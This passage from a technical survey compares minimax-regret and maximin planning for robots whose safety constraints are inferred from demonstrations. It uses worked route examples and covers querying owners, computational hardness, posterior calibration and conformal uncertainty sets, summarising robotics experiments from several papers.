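Suppose the planner knows the reward and the dynamics, and its policy has to satisfy every hypothesis in C. The payoff is then J_r(π) under all of them, because the hypotheses disagree about what the robot may do and not about what it earns. If V*_h is the highest reward of any policy that satisfies h, the largest regret is

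max over h in C of ( V*_h − J_r(π) ) = ( max over h in C of V*_h ) − J_r(π).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so minimising the largest regret over the robustly feasible policies means maximising J_r(π). Maximin also maximises J_r(π), because that is the worst payoff of π. Both criteria therefore reduce to the cautious program.

For the four routes, the first term is 10, and the Long way has a largest regret of 7. The result also holds for positive budgets. With a budget of 0.2 and all five hypotheses, the best plan earns 4.4 under either criterion, and its largest regret is 5.6. The largest regret is still useful because it is the most reward that caution can lose if the true constraint is in C. But an engineer who wants a less cautious robot has to drop hypotheses from C or stop requiring that every constraint hold.

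The argument requires each policy to have a single known reward. Suppose instead that Middle and North are certainly closed and South and the Long way are certainly open, but South earns 7 if its bridge is up and 2 if the robot has to detour. Maximin selects the Long way, which guarantees 3. Minimax regret selects South, because its largest regret is 1 and the Long way's is 4. The result is the same whether the uncertainty is about the reward or the dynamics.

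The argument also requires a policy that satisfies every constraint in the credible set. If none exists, the planner has to weigh one violation against another, and the criteria can again lead to different policies.

### Putting a price on violations

The other way to separate the criteria is to let the robot break a rule and pay for it. With a penalty of 8 per violation, the payoffs are as follows, with the regrets in brackets:

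| Hypothesis | Middle | North | South | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: nothing forbidden | 10 (0) | 8 (2) | 7 (3) | 3 (7) |
| h2: Middle forbidden | 2 (6) | 8 (0) | 7 (1) | 3 (5) |
| h3: North forbidden | 10 (0) | 0 (10) | 7 (3) | 3 (7) |
| h4: South forbidden | 10 (0) | 8 (2) | −1 (11) | 3 (7) |
| h5: all but the Long way forbidden | 2 (1) | 0 (3) | −1 (4) | 3 (0) |
| Worst payoff | 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
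| Largest regret | 6 | 10 | 11 | 7 |

Maximin picks the Long way, which is certain to comply. Minimax regret picks Middle, whose largest regret is only 1 lower, but the robot then has a 0.33 probability of a violation because Middle may be closed.

A robot that may randomise can lower its largest regret further:

| Plan | Worst expected payoff | Largest regret | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
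| Long way | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Middle 1/4, Long way 3/4 | 2.75 | 5.25 | 0.08 |
| Middle 1/2, North 1/4, South 1/4 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.22 |

The third plan is the best mixture of Middle and the Long way, and it gives up only 0.25 of the guaranteed payoff. The fourth has the lowest maximum regret of all mixtures, but it never uses the one route that is certainly open. Its regret stays low because it spreads the risk, so no single closure can reduce its payoff much, and because even the best route earns only 3 under h5, where the plan always breaks the rule.

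For single routes, the two criteria disagree only when the penalty is between 7 and 9. Both select Middle below that range and the Long way above it. With mixtures, they also disagree at high penalties. For any penalty k of at least 16, the mixture that minimises the largest regret takes Middle with probability 2/k and the Long way otherwise, so at a penalty of 100 the robot still takes Middle on 2% of its runs. Under maximin, it takes the Long way on every run once the penalty exceeds 7.

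The same penalty lets the planner choose a plan even when no route satisfies every hypothesis. If we add a sixth hypothesis that closes only the Long way, Middle becomes the best single route under both criteria. Among mixtures, the best plan under maximin is to take Middle or the Long way with equal probability, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2.5. The best under minimax regret is still the fourth plan.

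### Objections to both criteria

Maximin can depend heavily on one strict, improbable hypothesis. If C contains only h1 to h4 and the penalty is 8, a robot that takes Middle, North and South with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 5.67. Adding h5, which has a probability of 0.03, lowers the best guarantee to 3. The mixture that minimises the largest regret is the same with or without h5.

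Minimax regret has the opposite weakness, because a permissive hypothesis can determine the choice even when it is unlikely. Suppose Middle and the Long way are the only routes, and Middle is closed with probability 0.99. If Middle is closed, taking it has a regret of 1, because the payoff is 2 instead of 3. If Middle is open, taking the Long way has a regret of 7. A robot that minimises its largest regret therefore takes Middle, even though it is almost certainly closed.

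Defenders of either criterion can rightly answer that probabilities matter when the planner chooses C. A 95% credible set would drop the hypothesis that Middle is open, and minimax regret would then take the Long way. Switching to regret therefore doesn't make the choice of set any less important.

Regret also depends on which other policies are compared. If C contains h1, h2 and h3 in the example with the uncertain bridge on South, and the constraints are strict, the robot can still use only South or the Long way. But the best route permitted under h1 is Middle, which earns 10, so the largest regret is 8 for South and 7 for the Long way. The robot now switches from South to the Long way because of a route it won't use. Comparing only with robustly feasible policies removes this effect and restores the regrets of 1 for South and 4 for the Long way. That seems the better definition for a planner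 that has already decided not to risk Middle.

The most serious objection is that a penalty requires someone to say how bad a violation is, which a prohibition is supposed to make unnecessary. If Middle is closed because of a gas main, its owner may reasonably refuse to say how many units of reward an explosion is worth. One reply is that planning doesn't require an exact penalty. For single routes, it is enough to know whether a violation is worse than losing 9 units of reward. Regan and Boutilier use similar questions, such as whether the reward for a certain action is at least b, and note that an interviewer can rephrase them as a choice between two outcomes, one of them a gamble. A budget also implies penalties, which were the multipliers of 7, 5 and 4 in the linear program. But if the owner says that no reward would justify a violation, the constraint is strict and the robot must again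 take the Long way.

### Averaging regret over the posterior

A planner could instead minimise the average regret, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. This is the same as maximising the expected payoff, because the average of V*_h doesn't depend on the policy. With a penalty of 8, the expected payoffs are 7.36 for Middle, 6.80 for North, 6.36 for South and 3 for the Long way.

Some papers call this averaged criterion "minimum regret", which is easy to confuse with minimax regret. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, study a robot that learns to set a dinner table from demonstrations. If the teacher always puts the dishes down before the cutlery, the order may be a social convention or a coincidence. The robot therefore keeps a probability distribution over formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen, in what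 order, and what must never happen.

Shah and colleagues define four ways to satisfy such a distribution:

- **Most likely:** satisfy the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** maximise the probability-weighted satisfaction of all the formulas.
- **Chance constrained:** keep the likeliest formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then maximise weighted satisfaction of those.

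If the Long way were flooded, the other three routes would tie under maximum coverage, since each is open under three of the five hypotheses. Minimum regret would select South, which is open with probability 0.92. Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret for rules inferred from demonstrations and maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts.

Their chance-constrained rule chooses its set of formulas by ranking, like the credible sets that hold a fixed total probability. But it then maximises a weighted score instead of requiring the robot to satisfy every formula in the set. If the formulas conflict, the robot may break one to satisfy the others, so the rule is weaker than its name suggests.

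### Using regret to choose questions

Using regret to decide what to ask is less controversial. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that might dirty a carpet, move a box or leave a door open on its way to a switch. The robot knows that it may change some features of the world and must not change others, but it has not been told about the rest. It treats every unknown feature as one it must not change, then uses a linear program over occupancy measures to find the best plan that never visits a state where any such feature has changed.

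The robot may interrupt its owner once, to ask about k features. Let u(Q,F) be the reward of its best safe plan after asking about the features in Q, when F is the set of features it may really change. The largest regret of Q is the maximum of

u(Q′,F) − u(Q,F)

over all other questions Q′ of the same size and all possible F. The robot asks the question for which this maximum is smallest.

In the four-route example, suppose the Long way is certainly open and whether each other route is open is a separate unknown. If the robot asks about Middle, its regret is largest when Middle is closed and North is open. Asking about North would then have earned 8 instead of 3, a regret of 5. The largest regret from asking about North or South is 7, which occurs when Middle is the only one of the three that is open. The robot should therefore ask about Middle. With two questions, it should ask about Middle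 and North, which has a largest regret of 4.

Here the robot takes Middle only if the owner says it is open, whereas in the penalty example minimax regret sent it down Middle without asking. Because regret isn't used to choose the final policy, a badly chosen question can waste the owner's time but can't cause a violation. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, approximations in the search for a question don't make the robot less safe.

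Their algorithm shortens the search by ignoring features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the owner's answers. In their example, the fastest path crosses a carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the alternatives involve two boxes and a door, but a third box and another door never matter. Finding the four relevant features could require computing a separate plan for each of their 16 subsets, but the algorithm skips 11 of them. It also skips questions that can't be better than one it has already evaluated.

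In 2018, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, any of which the owner might mind getting dirty. A clear path along the edge ensured that a safe plan always existed. The algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search of the relevant features, and took much less time as k grew. A greedy method that builds up the question step by step did nearly as well for small k. The gap between the algorithm and the greedy method was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. All the methods did well when it could ask about nearly all of them.

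Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) considers the case where the robot starts without a plan it knows is safe. The robot now has a prior probability that each feature is free to change, and it tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. This objective doesn't involve regret, but it handles an empty robustly feasible set better than a penalty does, at least when someone is available to answer questions.

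Suppose both paths to the switch cross carpet 1, and one also crosses carpet 2 and the other carpet 3. The probabilities that the robot may cross them are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Asking about carpet 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a single "no" rules out both paths. A natural alternative is to pick the path most likely to be safe and ask first about the carpet on it that the robot is most likely to be allowed to cross, which takes 2.24. The method of Zhang and colleagues scores each question by its expected progress towards finding a safe path and towards ruling out all of them. In their 2020 tests, with 200 random grids for each setting, the method came close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, and their method took far less time.

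### Computing the policy when the dynamics are known

With known dynamics and a finite list of hypotheses, minimax regret is no harder to compute than maximin. The planner first finds V*_h for each hypothesis by solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − k c_h, where k is the price of a violation. It then minimises δ subject to the flow equations and

V*_h − Σ μ(s,a) [ r(s,a) − k c_h(s,a) ] ≤ δ for every h in C.

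This is a linear program over occupancy measures. For longer lists, Regan and Boutilier add constraints only as needed, like the cutting-set method for the cautious program. With a penalty of 8, the four-route example takes four rounds:

| Round | Hypotheses included | Best mixture | Largest regret among those included | Largest regret among all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 | Middle | 0 | 6 (h2) |
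| 2 | h1, h2 | Middle 1/4, North 3/4 | 1.5 | 7.5 (h3) |
| 3 | h1, h2, h3 | Middle 1/4, South 3/4 | 2.25 | 8.25 (h4) |
| 4 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Middle 1/2, North 1/4, South 1/4 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

The fourth column is a lower bound on the final answer, and the search stops when it equals the last column.

Minimising the largest regret becomes hard when the possible reward functions fill a polytope, which may have too many corners to list. Xu and Mannor proved this version NP-hard, as Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Maximin stays easy because a fixed policy's payoff is linear in the reward function. Regret also includes the best achievable payoff, which is a convex function of the reward. Finding the largest regret therefore means maximising a convex function, and a search can get stuck at a corner that isn't the worst one. Regan and Boutilier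 solve this step with an integer program that has one yes-or-no variable for each state and action. They found that the method needed few rounds, but each could take a long time.

An alternative is to list every policy that is best for at least one possible reward function, since only those policies can produce the largest regret. Each is optimal throughout a flat-sided region of the polytope, and together the regions fill it. The algorithm by Oh and Kim starts in one region, crosses each of its sides, and finds the best policy on the other side. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method. The number of policies can itself be huge, so the underlying difficulty remains.

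### Regret when the dynamics are uncertain

*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues) extends minimax regret to uncertain transitions, using a sample of possible MDPs. One of its approximations compares each action's immediate cost with the lowest immediate cost available in the same state. This is fast but short-sighted, because an action with a low immediate cost may lead to high costs later.

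Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, account for later costs as well. For a known model in which the agent pays costs until it reaches a goal, they show that a policy's regret satisfies

reg(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ gap(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s,a) reg(s′) ], where

gap(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s,a) V*(s′) − V*(s).

Here V*(s) is the lowest expected cost from s to the goal, and regret is zero at the goal. The gap is the extra cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. For example, suppose the lowest cost from a gate is 5, and a robot instead enters a lane at a cost of 1, leaving a lowest remaining cost of 6. The gap is 1 + 6 − 5 = 2. If the robot then incurs 1.5 more than necessary in the lane, its regret is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which equals its total cost of 8.5 minus the lowest cost of 5.

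The paper then claimed that applying this equation with the worst model at each step finds the exact minimax-regret policy for rectangular uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues attached a correction to the paper in February 2023, and the corrigendum in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) states that the proposition behind the claim is incorrect. The recursion works for one model because each step adds V*(s′) and the next step subtracts it. But the algorithm can use different models at successive steps, so the two values may differ and no longer cancel, which makes the result only an approximation. Regan and Boutilier had warned of a related problem with uncertain rewards, where step-by-step planning gives an adversary too much power by letting it change the reward at each stage.

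The equation for a single known model still holds, and a method for linked uncertainties still works. This method makes the adversary keep the same model for n steps at a time. Increasing n brings the calculation closer to true regret but makes each step harder to solve. A 2020 test on 250 simulated medical-treatment problems scaled the largest regret so that the worst method for each problem scored 1. The average fell from 0.60 at n = 1 to 0.50 at n = 3, while computing time rose from 5 seconds to 78. The short-sighted approximation scored 0.91 at n = 1.

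Engelen and colleagues have since shown why an exact, efficient method is unlikely. Even with rectangular transitions, finding the policy whose largest regret is smallest is NP-hard. Checking that a given policy's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard, meaning as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. For general polytopes of transition models, this check is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial stays at or below zero throughout a region.

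One of their examples shows how regret differs from worst-case payoff. A robot tries to get through a gate to a place worth 2. With an unknown probability x, it ends up on a side road instead. One policy drives back and tries again, and the other gives up. With a discount factor of 0.5, their values are (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and 1 − x, both of which are lowest at x = 1. The difference between them is

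x(1 − x)/(4 − x),

which is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. A planner that checked only the extreme models would conclude that giving up costs nothing.

Regret has a practical disadvantage for safety work. When transitions are rectangular, a planner can quickly check a policy's worst-case cost, but it has no comparably fast check for regret unless it has a finite list of models. In that case, it can solve one ordinary MDP for each model.

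Engelen and colleagues also suggest preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them as evidence comes in. In a simulated data centre with a maximum return of 2,080, the largest regret over 1,000 sampled environments was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. These figures assume that the agent always picks the best policy in its collection. In practice, after 10,000 trials with ten policies, the agent had identified the best one in only about half the runs, though the policies it recommended were nearly as good.

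Learning by trial suits uncertain cooling equipment but not uncertain prohibitions, because the trial itself may break the rule.

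## Testing the policy: lost reward, violations and wrong hypotheses

A robustly feasible policy satisfies every hypothesized constraint in the credible set, but an engineer still needs to know how much reward it loses and whether the set can be trusted. The engineer can work out the lost reward from the posterior, but can't fully check the set that way, because the posterior depends on the same assumptions that might be wrong.

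### Checks before use

The engineer measures lost reward by computing the policy's regret under each hypothesis. In the four-route example, the regret of the cautious route, the Long way, averages 6.19 over the posterior and is at least 5 with probability 0.97.

The next step is to find which hypotheses cause the loss. With positive budgets, the multipliers from the linear program identify them. With prohibitions, the engineer can remove hypotheses and plan again, but removing them one at a time may reveal nothing:

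| Hypotheses removed | Their total probability | Best route | Reward | Probability that the route is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single one | 0.03 to 0.50 | Long way | 3 | 1.00 |
| h4 and h5 | 0.08 | South | 7 | 0.92 |
| h3 and h5 | 0.15 | North | 8 | 0.85 |
| h2 and h5 | 0.33 | Middle | 10 | 0.67 |

Removing any one of h2, h3, h4 and h5 changes nothing, because h5 closes all three of the other routes and h2, h3 and h4 together close the same three. With hundreds of hypotheses there are too many combinations to try, so it is quicker to list some plans that earn more reward and, for each plan, add up the probability of the hypotheses it would violate.

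The engineer should also draw fresh hypotheses from the posterior and count how many the policy violates. They must be fresh because the policy always satisfies the hypotheses that the planner enforced. If the robot takes South, about 80 of 1,000 draws should close its route. If 300 draws produce no violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below 1%. When the constraints are budgets, the size of each violation matters too.

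The engineer can test the posterior on held-out demonstrations, set aside before computing it. If the demonstrator obeyed the rules, any hypothesis that forbids a held-out trip is false. The mix of routes can also be evidence against the demonstrator model. After one trip by North, the noisily rational model with β = 1 predicts that 59% of further trips will go by North, 22% by South, 19% by Middle and 0.4% by the Long way. Under that model, three or more of ten held-out trips would use the Long way with a probability of about one in 100,000. If that happens, the assumed rewards or β are probably wrong.

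Safe demonstrations can't show that a credible set is too lax. Suppose South is closed but no hypothesis in the set includes that closure. Every held-out trip avoids South, and the set permits avoiding it, so the trips look consistent with the set. To find this error, the engineer needs examples of violations or somebody who knows the rule.

### Two quadrotor experiments

In 2020, Chou and colleagues tested planners on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their own planner keeps a belief over the constraints consistent with the demonstrations, trades safety against cost, and replans as it learns more. The table gives means and standard deviations over true constraints drawn from that belief:

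| Planner | Maze: control cost | Payload: violations |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies every consistent constraint | 6.29 | No plan possible in the time allowed |
| Belief-based, replans | 1.28 ± 0.27 | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| Samples constraints and enforces them until no plan exists | Not tested | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 5.51 ± 1.65 | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

In the maze, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The quadrotor's laser sensor had a range of two metres. A plan could satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstrations, but its cost was about five times that of the belief-based plan. The optimistic planner treated unknown space as free and explored a likely dead end.

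The belief-based planner achieved its low cost without accepting collisions. Chou and colleagues required any possibly blocked point on the route to come into view while the quadrotor could still stop. The quadrotor could therefore approach a gap that was blocked under some hypotheses, check whether it was open, and turn back if necessary. The planner that satisfied every constraint fixed its path in advance. The difference between 6.29 and 1.28 therefore reflects sensing and replanning as well as caution. A fairer comparison would use a planner that satisfies every hypothesis still possible and replans as the sensor rules some out, but the experiment didn't include one.

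In the payload task, after a single demonstration, the quadrotor carried an unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain width. The weight limited how much thrust the quadrotor could safely use. Flying over every possible obstacle might exceed that limit, and flying around them all took longer than the 30 time steps allowed. The belief-based planner's first plan satisfied 69% of the possible constraints. If a sensor detected a violation, the planner switched to a contingency plan that satisfied as many of the remaining possible constraints as it could manage.

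The sampling planner added randomly drawn constraints until no plan could satisfy them all, then used the last feasible plan. It did not choose which constraints to satisfy, and Chou and colleagues attribute their planner's advantage to making that choice. The optimistic planner avoided only the region that every hypothesis marked as unsafe, plus a buffer, and replanned after each violation. Because the planners differ both in how they choose constraints and in how they respond to violations, the results don't separate the effects of these two differences. A cleaner test would give all the planners the same sensors and replanning rule.

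Chou and colleagues also compared predicted and observed numbers of violations over 500,000 trials. The share of constraints that each successive plan satisfies implies an average of 0.53 violations, and the observed average was 0.54. The true constraints in these trials came from the planner's own belief, so the match confirms that the planner calculated its risk correctly but doesn't show whether the belief would be right about a real building.

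### CoCoRL in a grid and at a junction

The 2024 experiments by Lindner and colleagues are more favourable to satisfying every consistent constraint. Their convex-hull method, CoCoRL, was safe and useful once it had enough demonstrations.

The first experiments used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells where the agent's visits were limited. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which learn a reward or penalty instead of a constraint. One version was given the demonstrators' rewards. A fourth baseline had perfect copies of all the demonstrated policies and ran whichever earned the most under the new reward.

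Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and its reward approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies. The imitation baseline matched CoCoRL on both the original goals and new ones. But it became unsafe when the demonstrations came from a grid with random slips and the test grid had none, because the copied policies visited the limited cells at different rates. CoCoRL constrains how often a policy visits those cells, so it could find a new policy that kept the visit rates within the hull.

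The second set of experiments used a driving simulator with a four-way junction and five random seeds. Each policy's features included the car's speed, position and heading, and whether it crashed or left the road. The methods were tested on the original tasks, on going straight after demonstrations of only left and right turns, and among aggressive drivers after demonstrations among defensive ones. CoCoRL was safe in all three tests, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, but violated speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. Imitation did better than CoCoRL on the original tasks but much worse on going straight, and it was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

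With few demonstrations, CoCoRL was safe partly because the car stopped before the junction, earning no reward, whenever the optimiser couldn't find a policy in the safe set. A low violation rate therefore has to be read alongside the reward and the share of runs that used this fallback. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy found inside the set was truly safe.

The experiments used synthetic demonstrations, and the true constraints were linear in features given to CoCoRL, as its theorem requires. None of the baselines enforced only the more probable constraints. The experiments show that learned constraints can be safer than learned penalties, but they don't measure how much reward CoCoRL loses by enforcing improbable constraints.

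### Why one safe set was usable

Chou and colleagues argue that satisfying every consistent constraint is impossible in most realistic settings. Lindner and colleagues prove that their hull is the largest set the demonstrations can guarantee is safe, and they find it large enough for driving. Both claims can be true, because even the largest guaranteed set can be too small to use.

One difference is that the driving experiments used demonstrations from up to hundreds of policies with different goals, while the payload task used one trajectory and the maze five, too few to show how far the obstacles extended. CoCoRL's hull also contains the demonstrated policies, so it always includes a safe policy if the starting conditions and dynamics stay the same. Chou and colleagues plan a path between a new start and a new goal, which no demonstration provides.

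The form of the constraint matters as much. Suppose one demonstrated path passes to the left of a tree and another to the right. CoCoRL can certify that choosing between them at random is safe. But the path halfway between them hits the tree, so averaging positions doesn't help a planner that must avoid obstacles. Speed and distance from other cars, by contrast, mean the same thing throughout a junction, so we can learn something about going straight from a demonstrated left turn. If CoCoRL had a separate feature for every position, it could certify only positions that some demonstrator had visited, and it would have much the same problem as Chou and colleagues' method.

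The claim of impossibility is thus convincing for cluttered spaces with few demonstrations, but too broad for budgets on a few well-chosen features. Even with such budgets, the number of demonstrations needed could become a problem. With n constraints and d features, the true safe set can have on the order of n^(d/2) corners, or 100,000 when n and d are both 10. CoCoRL can avoid losing reward only if the demonstrations reach the corners that matter for the robot's tasks.

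In simulation, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that needs only safe demonstrations led to safer behaviour than earlier offline methods. But it enforces a single learned constraint, so its results don't measure how much reward is lost by satisfying all the other constraints that fit the demonstrations.

### When the posterior itself is wrong

Enlarging a credible set helps when the true constraint has low posterior probability, but not when it is missing from the list of hypotheses. If there is a 10% chance that it is missing, a set with 95% of the posterior contains the true constraint with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Enforcing every hypothesis on the list raises this only to 0.90.

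Sometimes new data expose the omission. In another 2020 experiment by Chou and colleagues, a robot arm's program started with a model of the surroundings that contained one box-shaped obstacle, a shelf. The arm then bumped into a second box. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the free space the arm had crossed and the collision, so the program switched to a model with two boxes and completed the task. This check is useful, but here it revealed the error only after a collision. Demonstrations recorded by day would never expose the omission of a rule that closes the Long way after dark.

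Unsafe demonstrations can make a credible set exclude the true constraint more often as data accumulate. Suppose h3 is true, so North is closed, but the demonstrator takes North by mistake on 1% of trips. One such trip gives h3 a likelihood of zero. The probability that 100 trips include no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so a nominal 95% credible set contains the true constraint at most 37% of the time. With 300 trips, it does so at most 5% of the time.

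A likelihood that allows for mistakes fixes this example. Suppose the model gives the demonstrator a 1% chance of ignoring the rule on each trip, and the data contain one trip by North and 99 by other routes. With β = 1, h3 is then about 350 times as probable as h1, instead of having zero probability. The engineer still has to choose an error rate, but almost any small positive number is better than zero.

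A wrong model of the demonstrator can do similar damage even when nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a program infers the required distance from a gas main by averaging the distances one person kept on 20 trips, which vary with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The program treats the average as an unbiased estimate of the rule, but each person's usual distance differs from the rule by an amount that varies between people, also with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The program reports a 95% interval of ±0.44 metres, but the true standard error is 1.02 metres, so the interval covers the required distance only 33% of the time. With 100 trips by the same person, coverage falls to 15%. Recording one trip each by 20 people would be much better, because the data would then include the differences between people.

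Approximating the posterior can make a correct model overconfident. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a 2026 work on inference from simulated data, notes that computing a credible region requires the full posterior, which programs often have to approximate. One common approximation treats unknown costs as independent. Suppose the demonstrations determine the combined cost of a lawn and a path fairly well but not how it divides between them, so that the two costs have a correlation of −0.95. The usual variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, then gives standard deviations 0.31 times the correct values. A nominal 95% interval for either cost has only a 46% probability of containing the true value.

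### Measuring calibration

Credible sets are calibrated if 95% sets contain the truth about 95% of the time. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021) describes a direct test. The tester draws a true parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the approximate posterior and checks whether the credible region contains the parameter. The coverage is the fraction of many such trials in which it does. For inferred constraints, the tester would draw a constraint and simulate demonstrators who obey it.

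The test is worth its computing time. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) gives examples where actual coverage is very far from the nominal figure. But if the simulated demonstrators behave exactly as the model assumes, the test detects only approximation errors. The engineer should therefore repeat it with demonstrators who make mistakes, keep personal margins or value the routes differently. If coverage drops sharply under a plausible change, the reported 95% is a poor guide to actual coverage.

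Recalibration can help when the model is only moderately wrong. In simulations of a misspecified regression, *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) found that 95% intervals for three of the coefficients covered the true value 87% to 89% of the time. A correction made the intervals about a sixth longer and raised coverage to 93% or 94%. However, recalibration cannot add a constraint that the hypothesis class leaves out.

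In 2024 experiments with simulated robots, Subramanian and colleagues inferred constraints meant to be strict enough with 70% confidence. The resulting policies violated the true constraint on fewer than 30% of runs in four of five environments. The exception was a pendulum task that was hard for all the methods. In a walking task, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% lowered both violations and reward. With 80% confidence, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward while violations stayed below 20%.

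A violation rate below 30% doesn't establish 70% coverage. Coverage is the share of cases in which the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of runs that break the true constraint. The learned constraint could be too lax in every case and still lead to violations on only 20% of runs. Each environment also had one fixed true constraint, but testing a Bayesian posterior's average coverage requires many different true constraints.

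Subramanian and colleagues also measured calibration error on 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories in each environment. Calibration error is the average gap between how confidently a model classifies trajectories as feasible and how often it is right. Their method had a lower error than an earlier variational method in four environments and a similar error in the pendulum task. This is evidence that the method gives better probabilities for single trajectories, but it doesn't show that a set of constraints contains the true one.

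*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) tests coverage more directly in inverse optimisation, which infers the parameters of an optimisation problem from observed decisions. It computes credible regions under two models of error. In one, people choose the best decision but the data record it with noise, and in the other, they optimise a slightly wrong objective. Coverage was close to nominal in simulations where the data followed the assumed model, and the regions shrank with more data. The method infers an unknown objective when the feasible decisions are known, so the result doesn't carry over directly to hidden constraints.

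### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a correct posterior. The program scores how badly each held-out example fits, then sets a limit high enough that a new example's score will probably not exceed it. With 19 held-out examples and a target of 95%, the limit is the largest of the 19 scores, because a new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Demonstrations from summer and a deployment in winter would probably not be exchangeable.

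*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) applies this to objectives inferred from decisions. The method estimates the objective's parameters from one part of the data. For each decision in the other part, it finds the smallest change to the estimate's direction that would make the decision optimal. A high quantile of these changes sets the size of the uncertainty set, and a robust planner then guards against all the parameter values in that set.

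In simulations from 2024 with 1,000 decision-makers, this method reduced the average shortfall from the true optimum by 20% to 30% on shortest-path problems and by 40% to 57% on knapsack problems, compared with using a single estimate. The sets' coverage exceeded the target with 50 held-out decisions and came closer to it with 100 or 200. Because the method splits the data, it brought no benefit on shortest-path problems when there were only 160 decisions in total.

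Lin and colleagues guarantee only that the set probably contains some parameter that makes the next decision optimal, which need not be the true one. This difference would also matter for constraints, because a set containing only h2 explains every trip by North even if South is closed too.

Other conformal methods can cover the uncertain quantity itself because they have examples where someone observed it. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses labelled outcomes to calibrate learned constraints. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) estimates how both miscoverage and regret change as a planner becomes more cautious, which is the tradeoff an engineer faces when choosing a credible set. It splits the data so that the estimates stay valid after someone uses them to choose a level of caution. *Learning Polyhedral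 Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) shapes its sets to improve decisions, and its coverage also depends on exchangeable data. Demonstrations lack such labels because nobody observes the true constraint behind each trip.

One solution is to ask people for labels. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025), a person watches runs of a robot's policy and stops any that become unsafe. The program records the states where this happens and treats any state close enough to one of them as suspect. It chooses the distance so that the suspect region contains, on average, at least a chosen share of future unsafe states. The method works with as few as 25 unsafe examples and needs no reward function or model of the demonstrator. If 10% of runs are unsafe and the program misses at most 10% of those, at most 1% of all runs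 become unsafe without a warning.

Feldman and colleagues also used the region to make a quadrotor more cautious, and tested it in 30 real flights over six navigation tasks. But the coverage guarantee applies to errors made by the policy the person watched. A robot that avoids the suspect region will visit different states and may fail in new ways, so someone has to watch the new policy before the guarantee applies to it.
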